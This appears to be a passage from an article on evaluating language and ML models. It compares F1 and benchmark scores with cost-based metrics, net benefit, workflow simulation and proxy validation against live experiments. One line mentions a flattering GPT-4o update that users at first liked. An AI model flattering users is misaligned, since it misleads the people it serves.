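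The pattern in education is similar. *Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) examined 204 papers on language technology for education from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 79.4% presented a system or model that never reached real users, and only 9.8% reported a genuine deployment. The share that measured an effect on learning or teachers' work is at most 9.8% and probably lower, because a team can deploy a system without measuring what it changes. Like Reiter, Gaudeau and colleagues accept that basic research may come before deployment. They are more concerned that papers on undeployed systems rarely discuss where the system might operate or who would have to be involved.

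*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) covers a single application, the analysis of students' comments on their courses. Of 421 studies, 61.3% at least demonstrated output that a teacher or university might use. Only 11.6% went as far as having intended users evaluate it, and 4.0% reached real use.

### Metrics in use before 2021

In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) analysed which metrics researchers used in results from Papers with Code, an online collection of benchmark scores. The data end in mid-2020, so they predate current language models. The team focused on 4,812 results from 491 datasets that used language-specific metrics, which excludes general scores such as accuracy and F1.

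Researchers reported BLEU, a metric designed for machine translation, on 61.1% of these datasets and ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, on 23.2%. Both count the words or word sequences that a system's text shares with one or more reference texts. In 80.2% of the cases where researchers reported BLEU, they reported no other metric.

Blagec and colleagues considered both inadequate, mainly because they often agree poorly with human judgements of quality. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and does not measure recall. If the reference sentence is "the patient cannot lift heavy objects", then "the patient can lift heavy objects" shares five of its six words with the reference, while "the patient is unable to lift heavy items" shares four of its eight. A score based on shared words is therefore higher for the sentence with the opposite meaning. Researchers had also used the metrics for tasks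 they were not designed for, such as question answering, and often failed to state which version of ROUGE they had used.

Better alternatives existed but were uncommon. METEOR, which accepts synonyms and had repeatedly agreed better with human judges, appeared on 7.9% of the datasets.

In a separate count of general metrics across all 2,298 datasets, including those for images, accuracy appeared on 37.9%, F-measures on 17.1% and AUC on 5.4%. None of the ten most common metrics in either list measures time, money or the quality of a user's decisions, partly because collections of benchmark scores are unlikely to include measures such as minutes per case. A metric's disagreement with human raters is not by itself evidence of a reversal, because a rater's opinion of a text is also a proxy for its usefulness.

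### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Newer benchmarks test broader abilities, such as reasoning, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, 29 experts assessed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

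One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A developer who used the exam to choose a model for invoices could easily pick the wrong one.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
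| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The lack of statistics makes reversals harder to identify, because a reversal requires a real benchmark gain. If two models score 80% and 82% on 500 questions, and all their answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. A company that adopts the second model and sees its work slow down may have chosen a worse model that scored higher by chance.

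Even a benchmark with high construct validity measures a model's ability, and not whether the model helps the people who use it.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of the papers had one main reviewer. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate.

### How companies evaluate deployed systems

The low rate of publication may understate how often companies measure effects. In *More on evaluating impact*, Reiter (2025) reports that after his survey appeared, several people from companies told him they run impact evaluations but cannot publish them for commercial reasons. Surveys of practitioners give some idea of what happens inside companies, although they rely on small groups of volunteers.

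In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and other tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs.

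Many of these organisations have a clear application metric. Increased productivity was a reason for building 80% of the surveyed systems, and the interviewed teams commonly measured it by the total time to complete a task. Yet only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or staff working without it. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break their agents. This suggests that reversals occur in practice, but Pan and colleagues give no scores or losses for these cases.

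Many small companies seem unable to tell reliably whether a new model is better than the one it replaces. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. They asked how confident the companies were, after each change to a model or its instructions, that the new version was better. Seven had high confidence, 17 had low confidence and two had none. Six companies used A/B test results to guide further development, and seven had no explicit evaluation criteria.

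Low confidence means only that the companies could not tell whether the new versions were worse. Lu and colleagues used the survey to justify their own benchmark, and 23 of the 50 companies they invited did not respond.

Interviews help explain why standard scores persist even where people doubt them. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Some consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran large benchmark suites to evaluate a finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". A data scientist working on content moderation had still chosen F1 because colleagues wanted one number and found precision and recall too complicated, but admitted that those colleagues did not necessarily know what an F1 score was.

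Academics also have incentives to use standard scores. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 61 people who evaluate text-generation systems, most of them academics. Of those surveyed, 77% ran evaluations mainly to report results in papers rather than to guide deployment.

### Why there is no known rate of reversals

These surveys show that researchers seldom publish effects on applications. How often a better benchmark score accompanies a worse result in an application remains unknown from them, because finding out requires a benchmark score and an application result for both models, and none of the surveys counted the studies that provide these.

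The published cases are not a random sample either. Reiter points out that companies are very reluctant to publish negative results about their products, which would make reversals look rarer than they are. But academics and non-profits may find a reversal more interesting than another confirmed improvement, and readers are more likely to remember and cite it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 model upgrades are reversals, a true rate of 10%, and that companies publish 5% of the other 900, or 45 cases. If they publish only 1% of the reversals, the literature contains one reversal among 46 cases, or 2%. If researchers seek out reversals and publish 20% of them, the literature contains 20 among 65 cases, or 31%. A reader who sees only the published cases can't tell which situation applies.

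A sound estimate would need a complete set of upgrades, such as every model change that a company tested in a year, with offline and live results for each. Amazon's comparison of ranking models comes closest among the studies described so far, but the number of reversals it found depended heavily on the choice of offline metric.

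## Metrics built from costs and work

An organisation can choose between two models without knowing how often reversals happen elsewhere. It needs labelled test data of the kind it would use to compute F1, plus an estimate of the time or money lost to each kind of error. From these it can work out how much labour each model would create.

### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average cost per item of a model's decisions. It equals the number of items with each outcome multiplied by the cost of that outcome, summed over all outcomes and divided by the total number of items.

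In the office with 10,000 messages, staff spend 3 minutes reviewing each flagged message and 30 minutes repairing the damage from each missed one. The old model (F1 of 0.800) requires 4,500 minutes of work, or 0.45 minutes per message. The new one (F1 of 0.805) requires 5,610 minutes, or 0.56 per message.

Readers can't easily tell from a figure like 0.45 whether a model is any good. In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Luciana Ferrer recommends dividing the figure by the cost of the best policy that ignores the content of the items. For this office, flagging nothing costs 15,000 minutes and flagging everything costs 30,000, so the divisor is the cost of flagging nothing, and the two models score 0.30 and 0.37. A score above 1 means the office would do better without the model. F1 does not show this. In one of Ferrer's examples, a system makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms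 on 1,000 items, 100 of them relevant. If all errors cost the same, the system is no better than flagging nothing, yet its F1 is above 0.6.

A developer can set the operating threshold by calculating the total cost at every possible threshold on one set of labelled data and choosing the one with the lowest cost. This works even when the model's probabilities are unreliable. The developer should then measure the cost on a second set, because the chosen threshold will usually look a little better on the first set than it really is.

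Test sets often contain a larger share of relevant items than the real workload. The office can correct for this by putting the share it expects, π, into Provost and Fawcett's cost formula, with the time for useful reviews added:

minutes per message = π × [3 × recall + 30 × (1 − recall)] + (1 − π) × 3 × false positive rate

The old model has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 1.05%, compared with 0.70 and 0.21% for the new one. If these rates stay the same, the old model is cheaper when more than about 0.9% of messages are relevant. Below that, the new model is cheaper because there are so few relevant messages to miss that its smaller number of false alarms matters more.

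Expected cost can mislead when it relies on an average over errors whose costs differ widely. Suppose 99 of the old model's 100 misses take 10 minutes each and the other takes 2,010, which still averages 30. If the new model misses the same 100 messages plus 50 more that take 10 minutes each, it is only 110 minutes worse than the old model, not the 1,110 that the average implies. When a few errors account for most of the total cost, it is safer to estimate a cost for each test item and add up the costs of the ones each model gets wrong.

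### Net benefit

People often find it hard to express the harm of a miss in minutes. They may find it easier to say how many messages they would be willing to read to find one relevant one. If the answer is ten, reviewing a message breaks even when it has a 10% chance of being relevant.

Vickers and Elkin built a metric on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), for comparing medical prediction models:

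net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of items and p is the probability at which acting breaks even. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives p as L/(L + P), where L is the loss from acting needlessly and P is the profit from acting when it helps. In the office, a needless review wastes 3 minutes and a useful one saves 27, so p is 0.1 and each false alarm cancels out one ninth of a true positive.

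- Old model: 0.0400 − 0.0100/9 = 0.0389
- New model: 0.0350 − 0.0020/9 = 0.0348

Net benefit is measured in true positives per item. A net benefit of 0.0389 is as good as finding 389 relevant messages in 10,000 with no false alarms. The new model is worse by the equivalent of 41 messages, which at 27 minutes each is the same 1,110 minutes as before.

If colleagues disagree about the cost of a miss, they can compare the models over a range of values.

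| Cost of a miss | p | Net benefit, old model | Net benefit, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.05 | 0.0395 | 0.0349 |
| 30 minutes | 0.10 | 0.0389 | 0.0348 |
| 15 minutes | 0.20 | 0.0375 | 0.0345 |
| 10 minutes | 0.30 | 0.0357 | 0.0341 |
| 6 minutes | 0.50 | 0.0300 | 0.0330 |

A manager who thinks a miss costs 15 minutes and another who thinks it costs an hour should both keep the old model. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them put the cost below 7.8 minutes, where p is 0.385 and the two models are equal. If a miss cost more than 285 minutes, the office should use neither model and read everything.

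Each model's flags stay the same throughout the table. If the models give probabilities, the developer should instead flag every message with a probability of at least p and recount the true and false positives for each value of p. A plot of the resulting net benefit against p is called a decision curve. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable values of p.

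If the curves cross inside that range, the office can average over it. If every value from 5 to 15 minutes per miss seems equally likely, the total time with fixed flags averages 2,500 minutes for the old model and 2,610 for the new one. For models that give probabilities, Flores and colleagues derived a version of the Brier score that averages losses over a chosen range of p. The ordinary Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, weights every value of p from 0 to 1 equally, including values nobody would defend.

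Net benefit also makes it easy to compare a model with treating everyone the same way. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives results for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.82. Its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for flagging every patient. This difference is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary interventions per 100 patients without missing any more cancers. That may well be worthwhile, but it is hard to infer from the F1.

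Miscalibrated probabilities can greatly reduce net benefit without changing AUC. Expected cost does not reveal the miscalibration when the developer can choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Choosing the threshold this way is reasonable if the deployed system will use the same one, but not if its users will treat the probabilities as accurate.

Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the higher expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This makes sense when changing models is free, but an office that would have to retrain its staff has good reason to ask for stronger evidence.

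### Limited review capacity

The calculations so far assume that staff review everything the model flags. Suppose instead that they have time for only 300 reviews and take the flagged messages in random order.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 500 | 370 |
| Relevant messages found in 300 reviews | 240 | 284 |
| Net benefit | 0.0233 | 0.0282 |
| Total minutes | 8,700 | about 7,390 |

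The new model is now the better choice, because more of what it flags is relevant. The old model is better again only if staff can do at least 448 reviews. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers) shows how to calculate the net benefit a model can achieve under such constraints.

A team that always reads the same number of items, K, can use an even simpler measure, the number of relevant items in the top K. Dividing it by K gives precision at K, and dividing it by the total number of relevant items gives recall at K. Flores and colleagues show that for a fixed K, both rank models in the same order as net benefit. The team therefore doesn't have to agree on costs, since it will spend the time on K reviews whichever model it uses.

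Counting items is misleading if some take much longer to read than others. A team with 400 minutes can read 100 documents at 4 minutes each, but only 50 if the new model tends to put long documents first and the average rises to 8 minutes. In that case the limit should be in minutes. These measures also treat an unread item as lost, which is wrong if the team can read it the next day.

### Work saved in searches that must find nearly everything

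Some searches can't stop at a fixed number. Medical researchers who write a systematic review, a study that gathers all the evidence on a question, may have to screen thousands of abstracts and can afford to miss very few. For this task Cohen and colleagues used work saved over sampling (WSS) in *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006):

WSS at recall r = (TN + FN)/N − (1 − r)

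N is the number of documents, and TN + FN is the number left unread once the search has found a share r of the relevant ones. The formula subtracts 1 − r because reading in random order would save that share of the reading anyway. Researchers usually set r to 95%.

Models A and B ranked the same 1,000 documents, 100 of which were relevant. A was better for a team that could read only 100 documents. But to find 95 of the relevant documents, people have to read about 869 documents with A and 371 with B, so work saved over sampling (WSS) is 0.08 for A and 0.58 for B.

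Cohen and colleagues tested a classifier on 15 reviews of drug treatments. It reduced the number of articles to screen in 11 of them, and by at least half in three.

The highest possible WSS is r multiplied by the share of irrelevant documents. At 95% recall, the maximum is 0.855 if a tenth of the documents are relevant and 0.475 if half are. Averages over collections therefore mix different scales. Kusa (2024), in *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation*, rescaled WSS to run from 0 to 1 on every collection and showed that the result is the true negative rate, the share of irrelevant documents that nobody has to read. This rate is 0.14 for A and 0.69 for B.

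Kusa also used the new measure to rank seven published models on Cohen's 15 topics. The rescaled measure is easier to interpret than WSS, but it made almost no practical difference to the ranking. Only two models changed places, and their average WSS scores had differed by just 0.0003.

Other problems affect both versions:

- Evaluators use the answer key to see when the search has reached 95% recall. A real team has no answer key, so it may read well past that point or stop too early.
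- The scores can be very noisy. If a collection has fewer than 20 relevant documents, 95% recall means finding all of them, so one document near the bottom of the ranking can ruin the score. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) found that identical reruns of one program gave WSS scores up to 0.144 apart on the same test data.
- Neither version, in its usual form, counts the documents people have to label to train the model. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) deals with this by calculating savings from the total screening burden, which includes the articles people have already screened.
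- Every missed paper counts the same. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) criticises this and proposes measuring how much each paper affects the review's result. Missing one large trial could do more harm than missing several small ones.

A team can convert saved work into hours and money, but it should also report how many relevant items were missed. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* tested rules for deciding which abstracts need a second reader. In a review of perinatal infections, the rule that saved the most work let the second reader skip 4,953 of 9,648 abstracts. At 1 minute and $1.50 per abstract, this saved about 83 hours and $7,500. The review still found 66 of the 68 eligible studies, so it saved about 41 hours for each study it missed.

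The trade-off between time saved and studies missed can be much worse. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* simulated replacing some human screening with software predictions. In a review of antipsychotic drugs, fully automating this step saved an estimated 201 hours, or 99% of the workload, but missed 35 (28%) of the studies in the final report, while a single human reviewer would have missed four. Full automation saved less than 6 hours per missed study.

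### Correcting a model's output

When a model fills in a form or drafts a note, staff have to check and correct the result. There are three common ways to measure that work.

Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final text. A program can compute it quickly. Comparing the draft with the version the user saved works best, because comparing it with a single reference text would penalise wording the user was happy with.

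The second measure is the share of cases that need no correction, which Mehra and colleagues call document integrity precision when they apply it to whole documents. The third is the time people spend checking and editing:

minutes per case = checking time + share of cases needing correction × time per correction

A small edit can take a long time because typing is often the quickest part of the job. On the German receipts described earlier, removing the extra words from the invoice number takes 12 deletions, but the clerk doesn't have to look at anything else. Correcting the wrong gross amount takes only 5 edits, but the clerk first has to suspect the figure and find the right one on the receipt. In a clinical note, adding a missing "not" changes very little text, but the doctor may have to reread the patient's record to be sure.

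The three measures can therefore give conflicting results. In this invented comparison, two models each draft 100 notes. The first makes a few factual mistakes, and the second makes many obvious formatting mistakes.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average edit distance | 12 characters | 30 characters |
| Notes needing no correction | 70 | 40 |
| Time to check all notes | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
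| Time per correction | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Total time | 380 minutes | 290 minutes |

The first model scores better on edit distance and the share of correct notes, but it takes an hour and a half more of the doctors' time.

Measured time can mislead because people who stop checking carefully will appear to work faster. A second person should therefore look for remaining errors in a sample of finished notes. Interruptions also distort the measurements, since a document may stay open while its editor is on the phone.

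### Computing cost and delay

A better model may cost more to run. Suppose a larger model would find 420 of the office's 500 relevant messages, with the same 100 false alarms as the old one. Staff would need 3,960 minutes instead of 4,500, a saving of 540. But if the larger model costs 4 cents more per message and staff time costs 60 cents a minute, the additional $400 would pay for 667 minutes of work, so the office loses overall. The larger model is worth using only if its extra cost is below 3.24 cents per message.

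Net benefit can be adjusted in the same way. Vickers and colleagues describe subtracting a "test harm" that reflects the cost or danger of obtaining a prediction. In the office, each minute of running cost per message would reduce net benefit by 1/27.

Delay matters only if somebody has to wait. An extra 2 seconds per message adds up to 333 minutes if a clerk waits for 10,000 messages, but it takes no staff time if the model runs overnight. Developers should therefore measure delay at the point where a person needs the result, using the hardware and document lengths they expect in practice.

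Slower models are not always more accurate. Kusa, Hanbury and Knoth, in *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews Using Neural Networks*, tried to replicate two neural networks for screening abstracts, then built a simpler model. It outperformed one of the networks on 18 of 23 datasets and was on average 72 times faster than the other.

### Simulating the whole workflow

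Adding up minutes of work can miss the delays caused by queues. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and one person handling them, the average time an item spends waiting and being handled is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If a reviewer can handle 100 flagged cases a day and the model flags 90, that average is a tenth of a working day. If a new model flags 95, the average doubles to a fifth of a day, although the reviewer has less than 6% more work, and at 99 it reaches a full day.

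Real workflows have shifts, priorities and deadlines, so a formula is rarely enough. A simulation runs past or invented cases through the process one at a time. It uses the model's actual scores or its error rates, and rules for when staff are available, how many cases they can take and what happens to the rest. The developer repeats the simulation with each model and compares the outcomes.

Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, did this with four models that predict which surgical patients will return to hospital through the emergency department within 30 days. These are not language systems, but the same method would apply. The team replayed 19,331 admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to such a readmission. On each working day, a simulated clinician saw up to eight of the highest-risk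 patients among those who already had a score. The team counted how many of these patients had returned, assumed that the clinician would have prevented 10% of those readmissions, and subtracted the clinician's pay from the savings.

| Model | AUC | Readmissions among patients seen, Mondays only | Net saving, Mondays only | Readmissions among patients seen, Monday to Friday | Net saving, Monday to Friday |
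|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | $52,640 | 437 | $181,330 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | $59,490 | 456 | $208,090 |
| Regression without lab results | 0.728 | 155 | $150,600 | 502 | $272,800 |
| Regression with lab results | 0.854 | 258 | $301,990 | 672 | $523,850 |

LACE had a slightly higher AUC than the regression without lab results, but it identified far fewer of the patients who would return when the clinic ran only on Mondays. Hospitals can calculate LACE only on the day of discharge, so a clinician who works only on Mondays never sees a patient who leaves on a Tuesday. The regression gives a score as soon as surgery ends. Net benefit did not show this difference either, since it was about 0.005 for both models at a threshold of 10%.

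The difference in AUC between the two models is well within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence of a reversal but better evidence that two models with similar scores can differ greatly in value. The gap narrowed from 64 readmissions to 46 when the clinician worked every weekday, because fewer patients left before anyone could see them.

The simulation's results depend heavily on the assumed 10% success rate. With that rate, the best schedule for the most accurate model is Monday to Friday. If the clinician prevented only 5% of readmissions, the published costs imply a net saving of about $35,000 for that schedule and $162,000 for Mondays and Wednesdays alone. Mišić and colleagues had no trial data from this clinic, so a hospital would need to simulate a range of success rates before hiring anyone.

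### Are custom metrics arbitrary?

Developers can pick whatever costs make their own model look best. A team can reduce this risk by agreeing on the costs with the people who do the work, and writing them down before it sees any results. A sceptic could also object that results from two offices with different costs cannot be compared.

Standard metrics also contain assumptions about costs. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and its uses, and found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. F1 treats errors inconsistently even when they all cost the same. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) shows that two systems with the same number of errors can have different F1 scores.

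Systems can still be compared when the metric uses custom costs. Ferrer points out that expected cost has long been a standard metric in research on recognising speakers and languages from speech, including in regular evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. Everyone in such an evaluation uses the same costs, so the results are as comparable as F1 scores.

Comparing datasets with different shares of relevant items is harder. One option is to divide net benefit by that share, so that a perfect model always scores 1. The two message models then score 0.78 and 0.70. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* notes that some decision scientists object to this, because the share of people who have a disease affects how useful a model is. Ferrer prefers normalised expected cost, where a score of 1 always means that a model does no better than ignoring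 the data.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the custom metric next to the usual ones, together with the costs behind it. For the message office, a full report could be this short:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Minutes per 1,000 messages | 450 | 561 |
| Net benefit at p = 0.1 | 0.0389 | 0.0348 |

*Assumptions: 5% of messages are relevant, a review takes 3 minutes, a miss costs 30 minutes, and staff review every flagged message. The old model takes less time if a miss costs more than 7.8 minutes.*

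Another office can apply its own review and repair times to the same precision and recall figures. If its reviews also take 3 minutes and it knows only that each miss takes at least 15 minutes to repair, it can choose the old model from the last line of the note alone.

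## Checking that a metric predicts the application's results

A custom metric is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If a review takes 5 minutes instead of the estimated 3, or staff work differently with the new model, the metric will predict the wrong total. A team can find these errors only by comparing the metric's predictions with the application's actual results.

### Weights from users' ratings

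In the 1990s, researchers compared two telephone systems for train enquiries. One asked callers to confirm each detail and completed more enquiries. The other confirmed details in passing, and its calls were about half as long. The researchers had no way to tell whether completing enquiries or keeping calls short mattered more.

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction ratings to decide:

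performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ is task success, the share of details such as cities and times that the system and the caller got right, corrected for chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of turns in the call. N converts a measure into standard deviations above or below its mean, so that measures on different scales can be added. Linear regression finds the weights, α and w, that make success and costs best predict the ratings.

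Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight per system.

| Average per call | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent repairing misunderstandings | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The regression weights task success by 0.40 and repairs by −0.78. System A is 0.24 standard deviations above the mean on success and 0.69 above it on repairs, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. System B scores 0.44. A developer who looked only at task success would choose A. With only 16 callers, however, the difference in performance is not quite significant.

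Long calls may still lower satisfaction, even though call length drops out of the formula. Length and repairs have a correlation of 0.91 in this data, so the regression can't separate their effects. The weights also describe only correlation, so reducing repairs might raise satisfaction by more or less than the weights predict.

Once a team has the weights, it can predict satisfaction without further surveys if the weights still apply. Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that the weights carry over to other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers used weights fitted on one system to predict ratings for another. The predictions were much better for a train timetable system than for a voice-dialling one, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users. By 2021, researchers mainly used PARADISE as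 a reference point for newer methods, according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021).

Satisfaction is also a proxy. A caller can be pleased with a call and discover the next day that the train doesn't exist, much as users at first liked the flattering GPT-4o update. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a company can raise satisfaction with its support system by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff. Nubank, the bank they work for, therefore also tracks the share of customers whose problem the automated system resolves.

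### Comparing predictions with past releases

A team that releases changes often can test an offline metric by comparing the change in its score for each past release with that release's effect on the application metric in a randomised trial. This test differs from checking whether a score agrees with human judgements of individual outputs, as Schultzberg (2026) stresses in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, and a score can pass either test and fail the other.

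The simplest summary is sign agreement, the share of releases for which the offline score and the trial moved in the same direction. In Amazon's product search, Wang and colleagues found that the best metrics agreed with sales in 98 of 101 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 92% to 99%. With only 10 releases, the estimate is much less certain, and agreement in 9 of them gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 98%.

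Sign agreement also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as always predicting improvement. Published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of successes, so a language model that always preferred the changed web page would be right about 75% to 85% of the time, according to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026). If 8 of a team's 10 releases helped users, always predicting improvement would be right 8 times, and a metric that agrees with 9 of the results is right only once more.

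Correlation takes the size of the effects into account, but noise lowers the measured value. In an example from Schultzberg, the true squared correlation is 0.6, but sampling error in both the offline and live results lowers the measured value to 0.24, so a team could easily reject a useful metric.

Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling error from the variances, but the correction needs data from many releases. Even with 200 simulated releases, estimates of a true value of 0.5 were typically off by 0.17 when noise was as large as the real variation. Booking.com's well-known comparison had far less data, with only 23 pairs.

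A team can use such a record to calculate how large an offline gain must be to release a change without a trial. In Schultzberg's example, a gain of at least 2.94 percentage points keeps the risk of a harmful release below 10%, and a loss of more than 3.02 points is enough to drop the change. The 80% of changes that fall between these two thresholds still need a trial.

Most teams run trials only on changes that already look good offline. These changes have a narrow range of offline scores, which usually makes the relationship between offline scores and trial results look weaker than it is. But Schultzberg shows that correcting for noise can make the relationship look too strong. If the remaining variation is smaller than the noise to be subtracted, the calculation gives an impossible result, and the standard fix turns it into a perfect relationship. In one example, a true value of 0.6 comes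 out as 1. A team that knows its old screening rule can correct for it statistically. A team could also run small trials on a few randomly chosen changes that failed the screen, if they are safe enough to show to users.

Mixing different kinds of change can also make a metric look more predictive than it is. Suppose new models usually raise both the offline score and the live result, while edits to the model's instructions usually lower both. The two measures will be correlated across all the changes even if a larger offline gain doesn't predict which new model is better. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero within each kind of change and 0.81 when the two are combined. *PROXIMA* (2026) adds that a reliable proxy should lead to the same decisions across groups of users.

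A long record of past experiments can also help a team build a better metric. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses such a record to combine several short-term measures into one that predicts a long-term outcome. The method resembles PARADISE, but it predicts long-term results instead of satisfaction ratings.

### When a language model is the judge

Many teams now get their offline scores by asking a language model to grade outputs. They usually check its grades against people's, which is necessary but not enough to show that the scores predict the application's results. In *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com*, Agapaki and Gill (2026) used a language model whose grades agreed with people's 93% of the time. By its grades, a new search model raised the share of top-ten results in the right product category from 73.4% to 76.0%.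 A two-week A/B test then found no significant difference in clicks or in products added to the basket.

The test covered only searches of three words or more, which limited its power and may explain the flat result. The choice of metric may also explain it. Both models placed 41.2% of relevant products in the top ten, so a team relying on that measure would have expected little change.

The judge may also be grading the wrong quality. Schultzberg analysed 183 tests of news headlines, in which a language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The live outcome was clicks, and a clear headline can remove the reason to click. After correction for noise, the squared correlation between the ratings and clicks was 0.023. An editor would have needed a rating gain of 134 points to release a headline without a trial, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

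A judge that is slightly biased against a new model's style can reverse the result of a comparison. In this example, based on Schultzberg's figures, each model gives 10,000 answers. The judge passes 90% of the old model's good answers but only 87% of the new model's, and it wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 6,300 | 6,500 |
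| Good answers the judge passes | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 185 | 175 |
| Total passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The new model is 2 points better, but its metric score is 0.25 points lower. Testing more answers only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. To detect the bias, people have to label a sample of answers from both models.

Some judges do predict live results. Gupta and colleagues compared about ten versions of an assistant that helps Nubank's customers find undelivered bank cards. Versions in which the judge counted fewer failures also had more satisfied customers. The two that reduced failures most, by roughly 20 to 25 points, raised the satisfaction score by 37 points over the first version. But the team had used the judge to screen out weak versions, and some of the changes were large, such as letting the assistant order a replacement card. The result is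 therefore better evidence that the judge detects big improvements than that it can pick the better of two similar versions.

The strongest recent test is Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a classifier that predicts whether a user will return to an AI assistant within six hours and calibrated its scores against the results of live experiments. They then fixed the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They counted a prediction only when its interval excluded zero, and scored the predictions by F1.

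| | Classifier alone | Calibrated system |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of predictions | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |

The 113 comparisons are not independent, because some share a group of users. Agreement was also weaker between models of similar capability. The outcome was engagement, which can rise for bad reasons. Meta uses the system to decide which changes to test first, but still relies on randomised experiments before a launch.

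### A release rule

A team with a well-tested proxy still has to decide what to do when measures conflict. *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?* (2025), from the job site Indeed, recommends choosing releases by product metrics and using scores for individual models as guardrails. Product metrics can also mislead. Job seekers may send more applications because their results are poor, just as people made more queries when Bing's search results were bad.

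A release rule specifies in advance what must improve and what must not get worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses. At least one success metric must improve, and every guardrail metric must stay within its limit. Spotify also checks all metrics for signs of harm and tests whether the experiment ran correctly, for example whether the two groups have the planned sizes.

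A guardrail is stricter than a requirement for "no significant change", because even a large loss may not be statistically significant in a small trial. To pass a guardrail, the trial has to rule out a loss bigger than the limit, so the whole confidence interval must be on the safe side of that limit.

Every additional guardrail makes it harder to release a harmless change. If each of five guardrails has an 80% chance of passing such a change, and they are independent, all five will pass it only 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 96% guarantees at least an 80% chance that all five pass it, but requires a larger trial.

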